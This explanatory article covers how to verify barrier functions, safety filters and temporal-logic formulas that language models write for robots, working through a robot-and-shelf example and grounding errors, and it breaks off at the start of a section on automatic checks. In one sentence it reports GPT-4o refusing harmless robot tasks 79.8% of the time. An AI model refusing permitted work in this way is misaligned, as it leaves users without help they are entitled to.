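# Checking safety constraints, barrier functions and temporal-logic specifications written by language models

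## What has to be certified, and what a certificate proves

Safety verification is the part of control engineering that tries to prove, before a machine runs, that it can never reach a dangerous state. The proof needs a mathematical model of how the machine moves, a precise description of the states to avoid, and usually a further function or formula that the argument relies on. Specialists used to write all of this by hand, but researchers now also give the job to large language models. The language model is given a description of a scene, such as a warehouse aisle with a glass shelf at the end, and returns unsafe regions, rules about what may happen and when, and functions meant to show that the robot stays safe. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) had language models propose such functions for 100 test systems. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave a newer model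 105 problems, some about safety and some about stability.

The language model returns a candidate, which is a formula or function that has not yet been checked. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on a real machine. The language model adjusts goals and constraints over seconds or minutes, a conventional controller runs the motors at millisecond rates, and a safety filter screens the language model's requests. This works if the filter is correct, so when the language model has also written the function inside the filter, someone has to check that function before the filter is used.

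### A robot and a shelf

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time, the rule gives the rate of change of the state; in discrete time, it gives the next state from the present one. A safety question also specifies an initial set of states the system may start in and an unsafe set of states it must never enter. The system is safe if no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set.

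A robot rolling straight towards a glass shelf must stay at least 0.5 m from it. The robot can brake at up to 2 m/s² and does not reverse. Its state consists of its distance d from the shelf, in metres, and its speed v towards the shelf, in metres per second. If a is the braking it applies (a negative a means speeding up), then d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate −a. The unsafe set is every state with d below 0.5, and the initial set is every state with d at least 4 and v at most 3.

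A language model that has to supply a function which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not might well offer this:

h1 = d − 0.5

The flaw in h1 is easy to miss at first: it does not depend on v. If the robot cruises until d = 2.5 with v still at 3, h1 is +2, which suggests a two-metre margin. But a robot that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At full braking that is 9/4, or 2.25 m, so the robot comes to rest 0.25 m from the glass, inside the unsafe set. At 2.5 m it was still outside that set but could no longer avoid entering it.

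A candidate that allows for braking is

h3 = d − 0.5 − v²/3

In h3 = d − 0.5 − v²/3, the last term is the stopping distance at 1.5 m/s², and the 3 in it gives h3 its name. h3 is therefore the clearance that would be left, beyond the required half metre, if the robot braked at 1.5 m/s² from now on. At d = 2.5 and v = 3, it equals −1. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general method, in which h is the smallest margin that occurs when the system follows a chosen evasive manoeuvre from its present state.

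Basing h3 on braking at 1.5 instead of 2 excludes some safe states. At d = 3 and v = 3, for instance, h3 is negative although full braking would stop the robot at an acceptable 0.75 m. In exchange, the robot has spare braking power whenever h3 is positive.

### Barrier certificates

What would turn either function into a proof? Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, supplied the standard answer. A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In the form that most checkers now use, a smooth function h has to meet three conditions:

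1. h is at least 0 at every initial state.
2. h is below 0 at every unsafe state.
3. At every state where h equals 0, h is increasing as the system moves.

The Lie derivative of h is the rate at which h changes along the motion, and one can compute it from the model by the chain rule without knowing the trajectory. Discrete time has no such rate, so Cao and colleagues replace the last condition with the requirement that if h is at least 0 in one state, it is also at least 0 in the next. Taheri and colleagues use a stricter version, in which no step from any state may lower h. Each condition is an inequality over infinitely many states, and the checker must prove each condition separately.

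A trajectory starts with h at 0 or above, and it can reach an unsafe state only if h becomes negative. Because h changes continuously, it would have to pass through 0 first. But h is rising wherever it is 0, so it cannot become negative, and the trajectory never reaches the unsafe set, however long it runs. In discrete time, the same conclusion follows by induction over the steps. The method is appealing mainly because it doesn't require solving the equations of motion or computing the reachable set (all the states the system can get to).

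The guarantee has two limits. First, it covers a trajectory only while the trajectory stays inside the domain over which the conditions hold, as Cao and colleagues state in their problem definition. If someone verifies h3 for speeds up to 3 m/s and a shove sends the robot off at 4 m/s, the proof no longer applies. Second, a discrete-time proof covers only the instants at which the model takes its steps. At ten steps a second, a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 30 cm between steps.

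Prajna and Jadbabaie originally used a weaker form of the third condition, requiring only that h not be falling where it equals 0. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that this is unsound in certain degenerate cases. Konda, Ames and Coogan cite a one-dimensional example in *Characterizing Safety*. Let h = x³, and let x decrease at the constant rate 1. The Lie derivative of h is −3x², which is 0 at x = 0, so the weaker condition holds there. Yet x passes through 0 and h becomes negative.

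One repair is to require that h strictly increase at 0, as in the list above. Another is to keep the weak inequality but require the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary, which rules out x³. Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a version in which h may not decrease anywhere in the domain, not just on the boundary, and that version is sound without repair.

The choice of condition matters even in the shelf example. Under full braking, the Lie derivative of h3 is −v + (2v/3)·2 = v/3, which is never negative. h3 is at least 0.5 on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set. It therefore satisfies the version of the condition that requires h never to decrease anywhere, which proves that the braking robot is safe. This calculation was done by hand, but sum-of-squares programming can do it by computer. However, h3 fails the strict version, because when the robot stands still at exactly 0.5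 m, h3 is 0 and not increasing. A checker that uses the strict condition would reject a valid function because of that one state.

h1 fails all of these versions. Its Lie derivative is −v, so if the robot is moving at all when it crosses the 0.5 m line, h1 is falling there.

The braking robot is still safe, because full braking from anywhere in the initial set stops it at least 1.75 m from the glass. A failed candidate rules out only that particular proof. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that some safe systems have no barrier certificate, but also proves a partial converse. If a system stays safe under some small disturbance of its motion, the region outside the unsafe set is bounded, and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch even at their edges, then a barrier certificate exists, though it may still be hard to find.

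### Control barrier functions and safety filters

So far the robot's brakes have been locked on. A working robot has a planner that issues commands to move it toward a goal, and we need to know which of those commands are acceptable.

A control barrier function (CBF) is a barrier for a system with inputs. It requires that at every safe state some allowed input keeps the system safe. In the form that Ames and colleagues set out, there must be an allowed input at each state for which

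rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, most simply a positive constant times h. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. As h shrinks it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller which respects this inequality, and whose commands do not jump as the state changes, keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0, again provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary.

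For the shelf, take α(h) = h. The Lie derivative of h3 with braking a is −v + (2v/3)·a, so for a moving robot the inequality rearranges to

a ≥ 1.5 · (1 − h3/v)

With v = 3 and the shelf 10 m away, the right-hand side is −1.75, and the planner may speed up at anything to 1.75 m/s². At 5 m the robot has to brake at 0.75 m/s² or more. At 3.5 m h3 reaches 0 and the requirement is 1.5. It never exceeds 1.5 while h3 is at least 0, and the brakes can deliver 2, so an acceptable command always exists. (At a standstill a drops out of the inequality, which then permits any command, even on the 0.5 m line itself. There it is the ban on jumps that stops the robot from driving forward.)

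A safety filter is a program that changes a commanded input as little as possible so that the barrier condition holds. If p is the braking that the planner asks for, the filter solves this small problem at every control cycle:

minimise (a − p)² subject to −v + (2v/3)·a ≥ −h3 and a ≤ 2

Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The limit a ≤ 2 is easy to leave out, but a function that passes the test for unlimited inputs can be useless on a robot with limited braking. Ames and colleagues write their basic filter for unlimited inputs and treat limits separately, while *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) builds the limits into both the definition and the filter.

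With h1 in place of h3, the constraint becomes −v ≥ −h1, which no longer contains the input. At d = 2.5 and v = 3 it reads −3 ≥ −2, which is false whatever the brakes do. The basic method requires the input to appear in the first derivative of h. Ames and colleagues call this the method's one critical restriction and add that most safety constraints on robots violate it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) works through a similar case, in which even unlimited actuators do not help. A plain description of a scene suggests constraints on position alone, so candidates like h1 are a natural mistake.

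*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a discrete-time filter that lets h shrink by at most a fraction s of its current value in each step. At s = 1, the robot may use up its whole margin in one step, and the filter acts only to stop it from crossing the safety boundary. With s near 0, the filter intervenes early and gently.

### Which sign means safe

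Everything above uses the convention that h ≥ 0 means safe, as do Ames, Ratschan, Konda, Cao and their co-authors. Prajna and Jadbabaie, Sogokon and colleagues, and Taheri and colleagues put the safe side at B ≤ 0. Setting B = −h and reversing every inequality converts the first convention to the second. Either convention works, but mixing them is dangerous. The shelf certificate is v²/3 + 0.5 − d in the *BarrierBench* convention. If someone pastes it into a tool that treats positive values as safe, the tool wrongly counts a robot standing 0.2 m from the glass as safe, with a score of +0.3. Language models learn from papers in both conventions, so this mix-up is one of the first things to look for in a candidate.

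### Rules about time

A barrier handles requirements of the form "never enter this set". Engineers use temporal logic for instructions about order and deadlines.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) works with propositions that are true or false at each moment. Here is one formula:

G (near → (slow U clear))

G stands for "always", the arrow for "implies" and U for "until". The formula means that whenever the robot is near the shelf, it must stay slow until it is clear of the shelf. In the standard reading, U also requires "clear" to become true eventually, so a robot that parks next to the shelf for good violates the formula, though it harms nothing. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the person who gave the instruction wanted to forbid that.

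Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and puts bounds on time in seconds:

G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5)

The formula requires the distance d to be at least 0.5 m at every moment of the next ten seconds. A trajectory's robustness measures by how much it satisfies or violates the formula. Here it is the smallest value of d − 0.5 over the ten seconds. Braking fully from d = 2.5 and v = 3 gives a robustness of −0.25, and the same braking from d = 4 gives +1.25. Robustness describes a single trajectory, so positive values on a thousand trajectories don't prove that the others satisfy the formula. A barrier certificate proves safety for every trajectory that starts in the initial set.

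### Three ways to be wrong

If a checker accepts h3, it has proved a theorem about two numbers, d and v, that change according to a given rule with braking of up to 2 m/s². Whether the glass survives depends on more than this theorem, and it helps to separate three questions.

*Does the formal problem match the scene?* The shelf may not be where the formal problem places it, or d may be measured from a sensor in the middle of the robot instead of from its front bumper. The floor may also be wet, which weakens braking. If the robot can brake at only 1.2 m/s², then at d = 3.5 and v = 3, where h3 is exactly 0, it needs 3.75 m to stop and hits the shelf. The theorem about h3 is still true, but it applies to a robot with stronger brakes.

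*Does the formula match the intention?* If the STL formula above used F ("eventually") instead of G, the robot would satisfy it by being half a metre from the glass at any one moment in the ten seconds, even if it then drove into the glass. The formula would still be well formed and a checker could verify it, but it would not express the intended constraint.

The mathematics holds if, for the given scene and intention, every proof obligation is true at every state it covers. Even with a perfect model of the robot and a perfectly clear instruction, h1 fails this test.

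Solvers and proof assistants check only the mathematics, where a machine can give a definite answer. A "verified" result therefore doesn't establish that the formal problem matches the world or that the formula matches what people meant. Someone has to check both by other means.

Even the mathematical question can't always be settled by an algorithm. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems in which space is divided into finitely many regions and the state moves at a constant velocity within each. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) recounts their result that, with three or more variables, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system reaches a given state. For discrete-time systems built from linear pieces, *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) puts the threshold at two dimensions. Very simple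 systems of this sort can simulate any computer program, so predicting where they end up is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program halts.

The outlook is better when there is a specific candidate to check. Sogokon and colleagues cite Liu, Zhan and Zhao's result that an algorithm can decide whether the system ever leaves the candidate's safe set if the equations of motion and the candidate are all polynomials. That is a good reason to have a language model propose candidates and a solver check them. But many robots have sines and cosines in their equations, and an algorithm that terminates in principle may take too long to be useful. A checker therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no. Cao and colleagues label a candidate "verified" when every obligation has a proof, "rejected" when the checker finds a state that breaks one, and "unresolved" when at least one obligation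 is still open at the end of the time budget. An unresolved candidate may be valid, but it adds no guarantee until the remaining obligations are proved.

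## Turning a scene description into a formal safety problem

Checking h3 requires a written definition of the state variables and their units, the dynamics (the rule by which the state changes), the input limits, the initial set and the unsafe set. The shelf example stated all five. On a working robot, they come from several sources, and the language model usually supplies only part of the unsafe set.

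*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a wheeled-robot navigation filter that accepts rules in ordinary language, such as not going under tables or slowing down near a crib. The system's division of labour is typical.

| What to write down | Robot and shelf | Feng and colleagues' robot | Who supplies it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and units | d in m, v in m/s | position in m, heading in rad, speed in m/s | engineers choose the variables, sensors measure them |
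| Dynamics | d changes at −v, v at −a | a simple car model in discrete time steps | engineers |
| Input limits | braking up to 2 m/s² | turning up to 1 rad/s, acceleration up to 3 m/s² | engineers |
| Initial set | d ≥ 4, v ≤ 3 | the robot's present estimated state | sensors |
| Unsafe set | d < 0.5 | obstacles on the map, plus whatever the rules forbid | the language model names the object and the margin, cameras locate it |

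The choice of dynamics can decide whether a candidate is valid. Several of the systems below leave out inertia. The filter commands a velocity, and the model assumes that the robot reaches it at once. Under that assumption even h1 = d − 0.5 is a valid control barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, and the filter chooses v, so with α(h) = 2h the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5), which the robot can always satisfy by stopping. But the shelf robot has inertia, and this rule lets it travel at 3 m/s until d = 2. Even with full braking from there, it hits the glass at 1 m/s. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, acknowledge the same limit for a robot arm, where safety in the simplified model carries over to the real arm only as far as the low-level controller tracks its commands.

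In all of these systems, engineers specify the dynamics and the input limits. The systems differ in how much of the rest they leave to the language model, which may pick values from a fixed list, describe the safe set, or write the barrier function.

### Picking values from a list

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, tested a narrow role for the language model on a simulated car that has to keep its lane on a road of unknown friction. A passenger asks for a faster or gentler ride, or comments on the road. The language model answers with four values:

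- the tolerated distance from the lane centre, e_max, which is 3, 5 or 10 m
- a first guess (a prior) for the friction coefficient, which is 0.3 for ice, 0.5 for a normal road or 0.9 for a dry one
- the uncertainty of that guess, 0.05 or 0.3
- the noise to expect in friction measurements, also 0.05 or 0.3

A formula written by the engineers turns the tolerance into a safe set. If e is the car's distance from the lane centre, the car is safe when

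φ(e) = 1 − (e/e_max)² ≥ 0

Like h1, φ contains a position and no speed, and Wang and colleagues note that an ordinary CBF constraint built on it would be infeasible. They put the condition on a probability instead. Let Ψ be the probability that the car stays in the safe set throughout a coming stretch of time, given the current belief about friction. The filter accepts a command only if

expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −γ(Ψ − (1 − ε))

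where 1 − ε is the required probability, for instance 0.9, and γ plays the part that α plays in a CBF. They prove that if Ψ starts above 1 − ε, its expected value never drops below that level. This is a statement about the average over many drives, so Ψ may still fall lower on a single drive. The program also has to estimate Ψ, which it did in one experiment by simulating 100 possible futures of 7.5 seconds each.

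On simulated icy roads, with five language models supplying the values, the car spent 96 to 100% of the time within 3 m of the lane centre. Two other controllers received the same kind of language input. One planned ahead with an updated friction estimate and stayed within that distance 39 to 60% of the time. The other added limits on tyre stability and did so 48 to 72% of the time. In a further test, the passenger wrongly described the icy road as dry, and the language models chose friction priors averaging 0.82 to 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements during the drive brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car still stayed within 3 m of the lane centre 94 to 100% of the time. The language models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that matters less when sensor measurements can correct their estimates.

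No sensor reading overrides the lane tolerance. The scores use a fixed limit of 3 m, but the certificate enforces whatever limit the language model picked. If an impatient passenger persuades the model to pick 10 m, the car may drift across nearly three lanes and the theorem will still hold. Some combinations of permitted values also make the problem unsolvable. Wang and colleagues tested every combination of the listed values on icy, wet and dry roads, 108 settings in all. In 71 of them, no controller reached even a 0.3 probability of staying safe, because the requirement could not be met from the car's starting state.

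*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) only to produce a caution score between 0 and 1 from the robot's camera images. The score sets α in the barrier condition, and a smaller α makes the robot approach obstacles more slowly. α cannot exceed a limit calculated from clearance and speed, so the score can only make the robot more careful than that limit alone would. In otherwise identical scenes, the robot left 1.14 m of clearance beside a harmless object and 1.55 m beside a person. Three controllers without the camera signal treated the two alike.

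A wrong score cannot move the boundary where h = 0. At worst, the robot passes a person as closely as it would have without the vision-language model. The weak point is again in the dynamics, because the barrier condition includes the robot's velocity but treats obstacles as stationary. When a simulated person walked across the robot's path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, the controller without the caution score collided. The extra clearance from the score prevented collisions up to 0.85 m/s, which partly made up for leaving the obstacles' motion out of the barrier condition.

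### Describing the safe set

A list of values doesn't help when the objects in the room aren't known in advance. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to decide which places a robot arm should avoid, given what it is holding. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o labels the space above the laptop unsafe, and its output also requires the arm to be cautious near the laptop and not to rotate the cup. The model chooses among 12 spatial relations but writes no geometry. The engineers' code takes the 3D points that the depth camera measured on the laptop, copies them upward beyond the arm's reach, fits a smooth rounded shape around both sets, and defines h to be positive outside that shape. When the model's output calls for caution, the code uses a flatter α. The safety guarantee does not cover the rotation limit, because the filter treats it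 only as a penalty that other goals can outweigh.

Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 constraints they had labelled themselves. When a single prompt asked for all the constraints, GPT-4o found 78% of the needed ones, and only 29% of those it returned were correct. With one question per object and relation, the figures rose to 99% and 60%. They tuned the prompt on validation data until it was accurate enough, so the figures may well be lower for new scenes. In 40 remote-controlled runs with the filter on, the arm never violated a constraint GPT-4o had generated, but hazards that GPT-4o overlooked were not counted.

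Feng and colleagues have GPT-4o fill in a template with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. They put 12 instructions to it five times each. It filled in the template correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight. The cameras then locate the object, and the filter simulates possible continuations to see whether the planned command leaves a way to stay outside the forbidden region. (Other systems recompute the whole filter by reachability analysis each time the forbidden region changes, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) recounts.)

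With Feng and colleagues' filter, a simulated robot with perfect sensors obeyed rules about places and distances in every run and rules about speed in 93% of runs. A filter that accounted only for ordinary obstacles achieved between 0 and 80%, depending on the type of rule. The robot using Feng and colleagues' filter also never violated the vaguest instructions, such as being extra careful near stairs, but it reached its goal in only 60% of those runs. They acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because it predicts only a limited time ahead and samples its simulations at random.

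GPT-4o is an old model by now. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, tested it in November 2026 alongside six newer ones on hazards between pairs of objects. Each model answered once in response to an ordinary prompt and once by calling predefined functions such as "avoid above". The share of hazards missed was as follows:

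| Model | Ordinary prompt | Predefined functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |

The functions also stopped GPT-4o from refusing harmless tasks, which it had done 79.8% of the time. But for four of the seven models, including the last three in the table, they raised the share of missed hazards. A fixed vocabulary makes the output easy for a program to use and seems to help weaker models. However, a stronger model can miss hazards that it found in free text, so switching to a newer model is a reason to measure the share of missed hazards again with the template in place.

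Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, ask for even less, only the name of the most dangerous obstacle. Their filter, AEGIS, corrects a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. An object detector draws a box around the named obstacle, depth cameras supply its 3D points, and AEGIS encloses them in the smallest possible ellipsoid. The barrier keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the robot's hand. On a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes, the robot avoided all collisions in 77.9% of episodes when it could only shift its hand, compared with 18.7% without the filter. When it could also turn its hand, the figures were 68.9% with the filter and 17.1% without. The filtered robot also completed more of its tasks because it knocked fewer things over on the way.

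### Writing the barrier

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues let the language model write φ itself. The prompt requires φ to be at least 0 at the lane centre and at most 0 at each edge of the tolerated zone. They report that more advanced language models returned valid functions more often and none of the functions copied the examples in the prompt.

One of the four functions they print is

φ1(e) = exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1

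The function equals 0 at the centre and about −0.63 at the edges, so it passes all three tests. But it is negative everywhere except at the centre, so a car one centimetre off the line would count as unsafe. The 1 may be a misprint for exp(−1). Subtracting exp(−1) would put the boundary at e_max, where the other three functions have it, and Wang and colleagues report identical trajectories for all four functions they tried. Either way, three test points are too few to determine a function.

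The trajectories are identical because Ψ depends only on whether φ is negative, which means functions with the same zero points give the same filter. Writing the barrier here is therefore another way of describing the safe set. An ordinary CBF filter also depends on the slope of h, so a language model can describe the right unsafe set and still get the mathematics wrong, as with h1. A solver can catch that mistake, but it can't detect that the unsafe set itself is wrong.

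### Why a proof cannot reveal a grounding error

Grounding is the step that ties a word like "shelf" to a region of space. A detector marks the object in the image, and a depth camera gives the distance at each pixel. Hu and colleagues, like most others, then use the standard camera equation:

point in the room = T · (depth · K⁻¹ · (column, row, 1))

K describes the lens, and T accounts for the camera's position and orientation. Each part of the chain can fail in its own way.

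A scene description can miss an object. AEGIS names one obstacle, so a second one gets no constraint. Glass is especially easy to miss because a depth camera may measure the surface behind it. If the camera measures a wall 0.6 m behind a glass shelf, a robot that stops 0.5 m from the measured surface will have driven 10 cm through the glass.

An error in the coordinate frame can change the distances that a safety constraint checks. If T has the camera's angle wrong by 2 degrees, an object 5 m away is placed 17 cm from its true position. If the distance sensor sits 0.4 m behind the bumper and the constraint uses its raw reading, the required half metre leaves only 10 cm in front of the bumper. Vision-language models have trouble with frames too. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which a wall fills the view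 of a camera on the robot's gripper during a collision. The model detects the wall but discounts it on the grounds that the robot's body is behind the camera.

Feng and colleagues' template stores numbers without units, so a language model can enter a value in the wrong unit. If someone asks for a limit of 3 km/h and the model writes 3 in a field that the filter reads in m/s, the robot may move at 3.6 times the requested limit, making its stopping distance about 13 times as long.

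AEGIS can draw too small a region around an obstacle because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray measurements. On a thin 30 cm rod with evenly spread points, this removes 3 cm at each end.

A proof covers only the problem as written down, so none of these errors can make it fail. An unsafe set that is too small even makes the proof easier, because h has to be negative at fewer states. If the detector finds nothing and the unsafe set is empty, the constant function h = 1 satisfies all three conditions for any robot. An unsafe set that is too large leaves the proof meaningful and only restricts the robot's movement, though it may stop the robot from moving at all.

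Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the program has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the hand and the obstacle. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to obstacles that the system misidentified, put in the wrong place or modelled as too small. They also report that parts of the arm outside the hand's ellipsoid sometimes hit things.

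Park and colleagues tested grounding that is right at first and then goes out of date. They placed an ellipsoid using the simulator's own data on the obstacle and then moved the obstacle. Across four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 50 to 90.5% of episodes, compared with 48.5 to 90% with no filter. When they updated the positions at every step, the collision rate fell to between 14 and 34%.

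*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) accounts for perception in its safety theorem. A vision-language model writes rules like "the area around the wet-floor sign is unsafe", and the guarantee includes the probability that the system detects an unsafe region at a given position relative to the robot. This makes the theorem's dependence on perception explicit, but the detection probability is itself an assumption that someone has to measure in places like those where the robot will work.

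### Checks that compare the problem with the scene

Finding a grounding error requires comparing the formal problem with something outside it. The most direct way is to draw the unsafe set over the camera image, so that a person can see immediately if the set omits a shelf or stops short of its edge. The system of Ravichandran and colleagues makes this easy because it marks the safe and unsafe regions in the image before converting them into a barrier.

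The overlay won't reveal a wrong T, though, if the program uses that same T to place the shelf in the room and to draw it back onto the image, because the two errors cancel. To catch the error, the program has to draw the shelf over a second camera's view or a floor plan with measured distances. AEGIS already combines two cameras, and a wrong T for one of them would tend to produce two displaced copies of the obstacle. But it then keeps only the largest cluster of points, which may remove the second copy that would have revealed the error.

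Programs can check types and units automatically. Each number should carry its unit, and the program should reject values outside a plausible range, relations that are not on the list, and objects that the detector cannot find with reasonable confidence. Unit checks also help with the engineers' formulas. Feng and colleagues' filter computes a margin in metres for a distance rule and in m/s for a speed rule, then takes the smallest of all the margins. One version compares that value with 0.25, the robot's radius in metres, so the robot also has to stay 0.25 m/s below every speed limit. This error makes the robot more cautious than specified, but a unit checker would have flagged the line even if the error had made the robot less safe.

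The easiest check is to evaluate the function at states already known to be safe or unsafe. For the shelf, a short list is enough to begin with. The function must classify a robot standing 0.2 m from the glass as unsafe and one standing 10 m away as safe. A barrier must also be negative at d = 2.5 and v = 3, where even full braking can't stop the robot in time. h1 fails on this last state, and a function with the wrong sign convention fails on the first. For φ1, one extra point halfway to the edge of the zone would have exposed the problem, since the function is about −0.39 there and should be positive.

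The same idea works on the physical robot. Someone parks it with its bumper on a tape mark 2 m from the glass and reads d. A value of 2.4 suggests the error comes from the sensor offset, and 2.6 means the camera is measuring the wall behind the shelf.

Engineers can enlarge the unsafe set to allow for errors that can't be eliminated. *CoSMO* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past mistakes to return a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If an object might be a cardboard box or a glass cabinet, the robot can keep the distance appropriate to glass. In simulated buildings, this cut collisions that involved an object's type by 61.6% compared with a planner that used only geometry.

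All of these checks apply only to the moment when someone makes them. Chen and Chandra's controller discards any caution score older than 1.8 seconds and falls back on geometry alone. An unsafe set also needs an expiry time, and the system needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, if no new set arrives before then.

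## Checking that a temporal-logic formula says what was meant

An unsafe set is not enough to express instructions like "drive slowly until the person has gone" or "be at the goal within ten seconds", so the language model has to write a temporal-logic formula. Software can check many properties of the formula, but the instruction exists only in English, so a formula can pass every automatic check and still mean something different from the instruction.

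### From a sentence to a formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into lifting, translation and grounding. For the sentence "whenever someone is near, drive slowly until they have gone", the steps look like this:

1. Lifting replaces each phrase that can be true or false with a placeholder, which leaves "whenever p1, p2 until p3".
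2. Translation turns the remaining words into operators: G (p1 → (p2 U p3)).
3. Grounding ties each placeholder to something the robot can measure. p1 might become "the person detector reports someone less than 2 m away", p2 "v is at most 0.5 m/s", and p3 "the detector reports nobody within 3 m".

An STL formula contains the measured quantities and thresholds directly, and the translator also has to set time bounds. Those are easy to get wrong. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, introduce STL with a rule for a robot that detects an obstacle within 1 m at some point in the first 60 seconds. It should move away and stay at least 1.5 m away for 30 consecutive seconds "within the next 50 seconds". Their formula is

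G[0,60] ((d_obs < 1) → F[0,50] G[0,30] (d_obs ≥ 1.5))

This lets the 30-second stretch begin as late as 50 seconds after the detection and end at 80. If the whole stretch must fit within the 50 seconds, the bound on F should be [0,20]. The English sentence allows both readings.

English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to test each step separately. Its thousands of sentences, generated from 43 templates, describe a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. Each sentence comes with two traces, which list the propositions that are true at each moment. One trace satisfies the right formula and the other violates it. A small fine-tuned translator called NL2TL wrote the right formula every time when given perfectly lifted sentences. Grounding was much harder. For example, a warehouse sentence may mention a "glass for alcoholic beverage" where the robot's list has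 wine_glass. The best language model in the test, GPT-4.1-mini, matched only 34.4% of the warehouse propositions correctly. The NL2TL pipeline's accuracy from raw sentence to grounded formula was 46.2% in the warehouse, 54.4% in search and rescue and 60.1% for traffic lights.

GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But the end-to-end scores may be too high. They are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both sample traces, yet in the warehouse no language model grounded every proposition correctly in more than 13% of sentences. Many formulas with a wrong name in them seem to have passed the two-trace test.

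### Traces that separate right from wrong

A short trace is often the quickest way to see what is wrong with a formula. In the table, "near" means that a person is near the robot, and "clear" means that the person has gone. W (weak until) is like U, except that "clear" need never become true as long as the robot stays slow.

| Intended formula | Formula as written | Trace on which they differ | Which one accepts it |
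|---|---|---|---|
| G (near → slow) | G (near ∧ slow) | Nobody is near and the robot drives fast | the intended one |
| G (near → (slow W clear)) | G (near → (slow U clear)) | Someone stays near for good and the robot stays slow | the intended one |
| G (human_near → slow) | G (humna_near → slow) | Someone is near and the robot drives fast | the wrong one |
| G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5), in seconds | G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5), in steps of 0.1 s | The robot starts at d = 4, keeps going at 3 m/s and hits the glass after 1.33 s | the wrong one |

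The mistaken ∧ and the strong until forbid acceptable behaviour. Somebody will probably notice, because a robot alone in the aisle violates G (near ∧ slow) even when it drives slowly. The other two errors are more dangerous because they permit what the rule should forbid. In the usual semantics, a proposition that does not appear at a given moment counts as false. Nothing ever sets the misspelled humna_near, so it is always false and the implication is always true. If the time bound counts steps instead of seconds, the formula covers only the first second of driving. The robot is then still 1 m from the glass, and it crosses the half-metre line a sixth of a second later.

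Implications go wrong in subtler ways too. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements taken from real software documents, with five attempts at each. One requirement permits a manual override except under two conditions, here E and H. GPT-5 mini wrote

G ((a ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬H) → X p)

where a means that the automatic mode is active, p that the override is permitted, and X "at the next step". Suppose E holds and the system permits the override anyway. The left side is false, so the formula is true. It grants a permission and prohibits nothing. A robot rule like "you may drive fast unless someone is near" invites the same mistake. Across all six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were right.

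Fang and colleagues give a similar example in STL. The instruction had the form "whenever A happens in the next 500 time units, do B", and a fine-tuned Llama model began its formula with F[0,500] instead of the correct G[0,500]. Since the implication is true whenever A is false, one moment without A in that interval satisfies the entire formula.

Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 got the most right on the first attempt (83%) and GPT-5 mini the fewest (63%). The most common errors were a missing part of the requirement (32 cases), a badly worded proposition (29) and logic that could be true even when the system violates the requirement (23). The requirement that most of these 2025 models got wrong was short and looked simple, so a requirement's length is a poor guide to how carefully someone should check its formula.

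### Checks that a program can run

Here is how five automatic checks deal with the wrong formulas from the table above:

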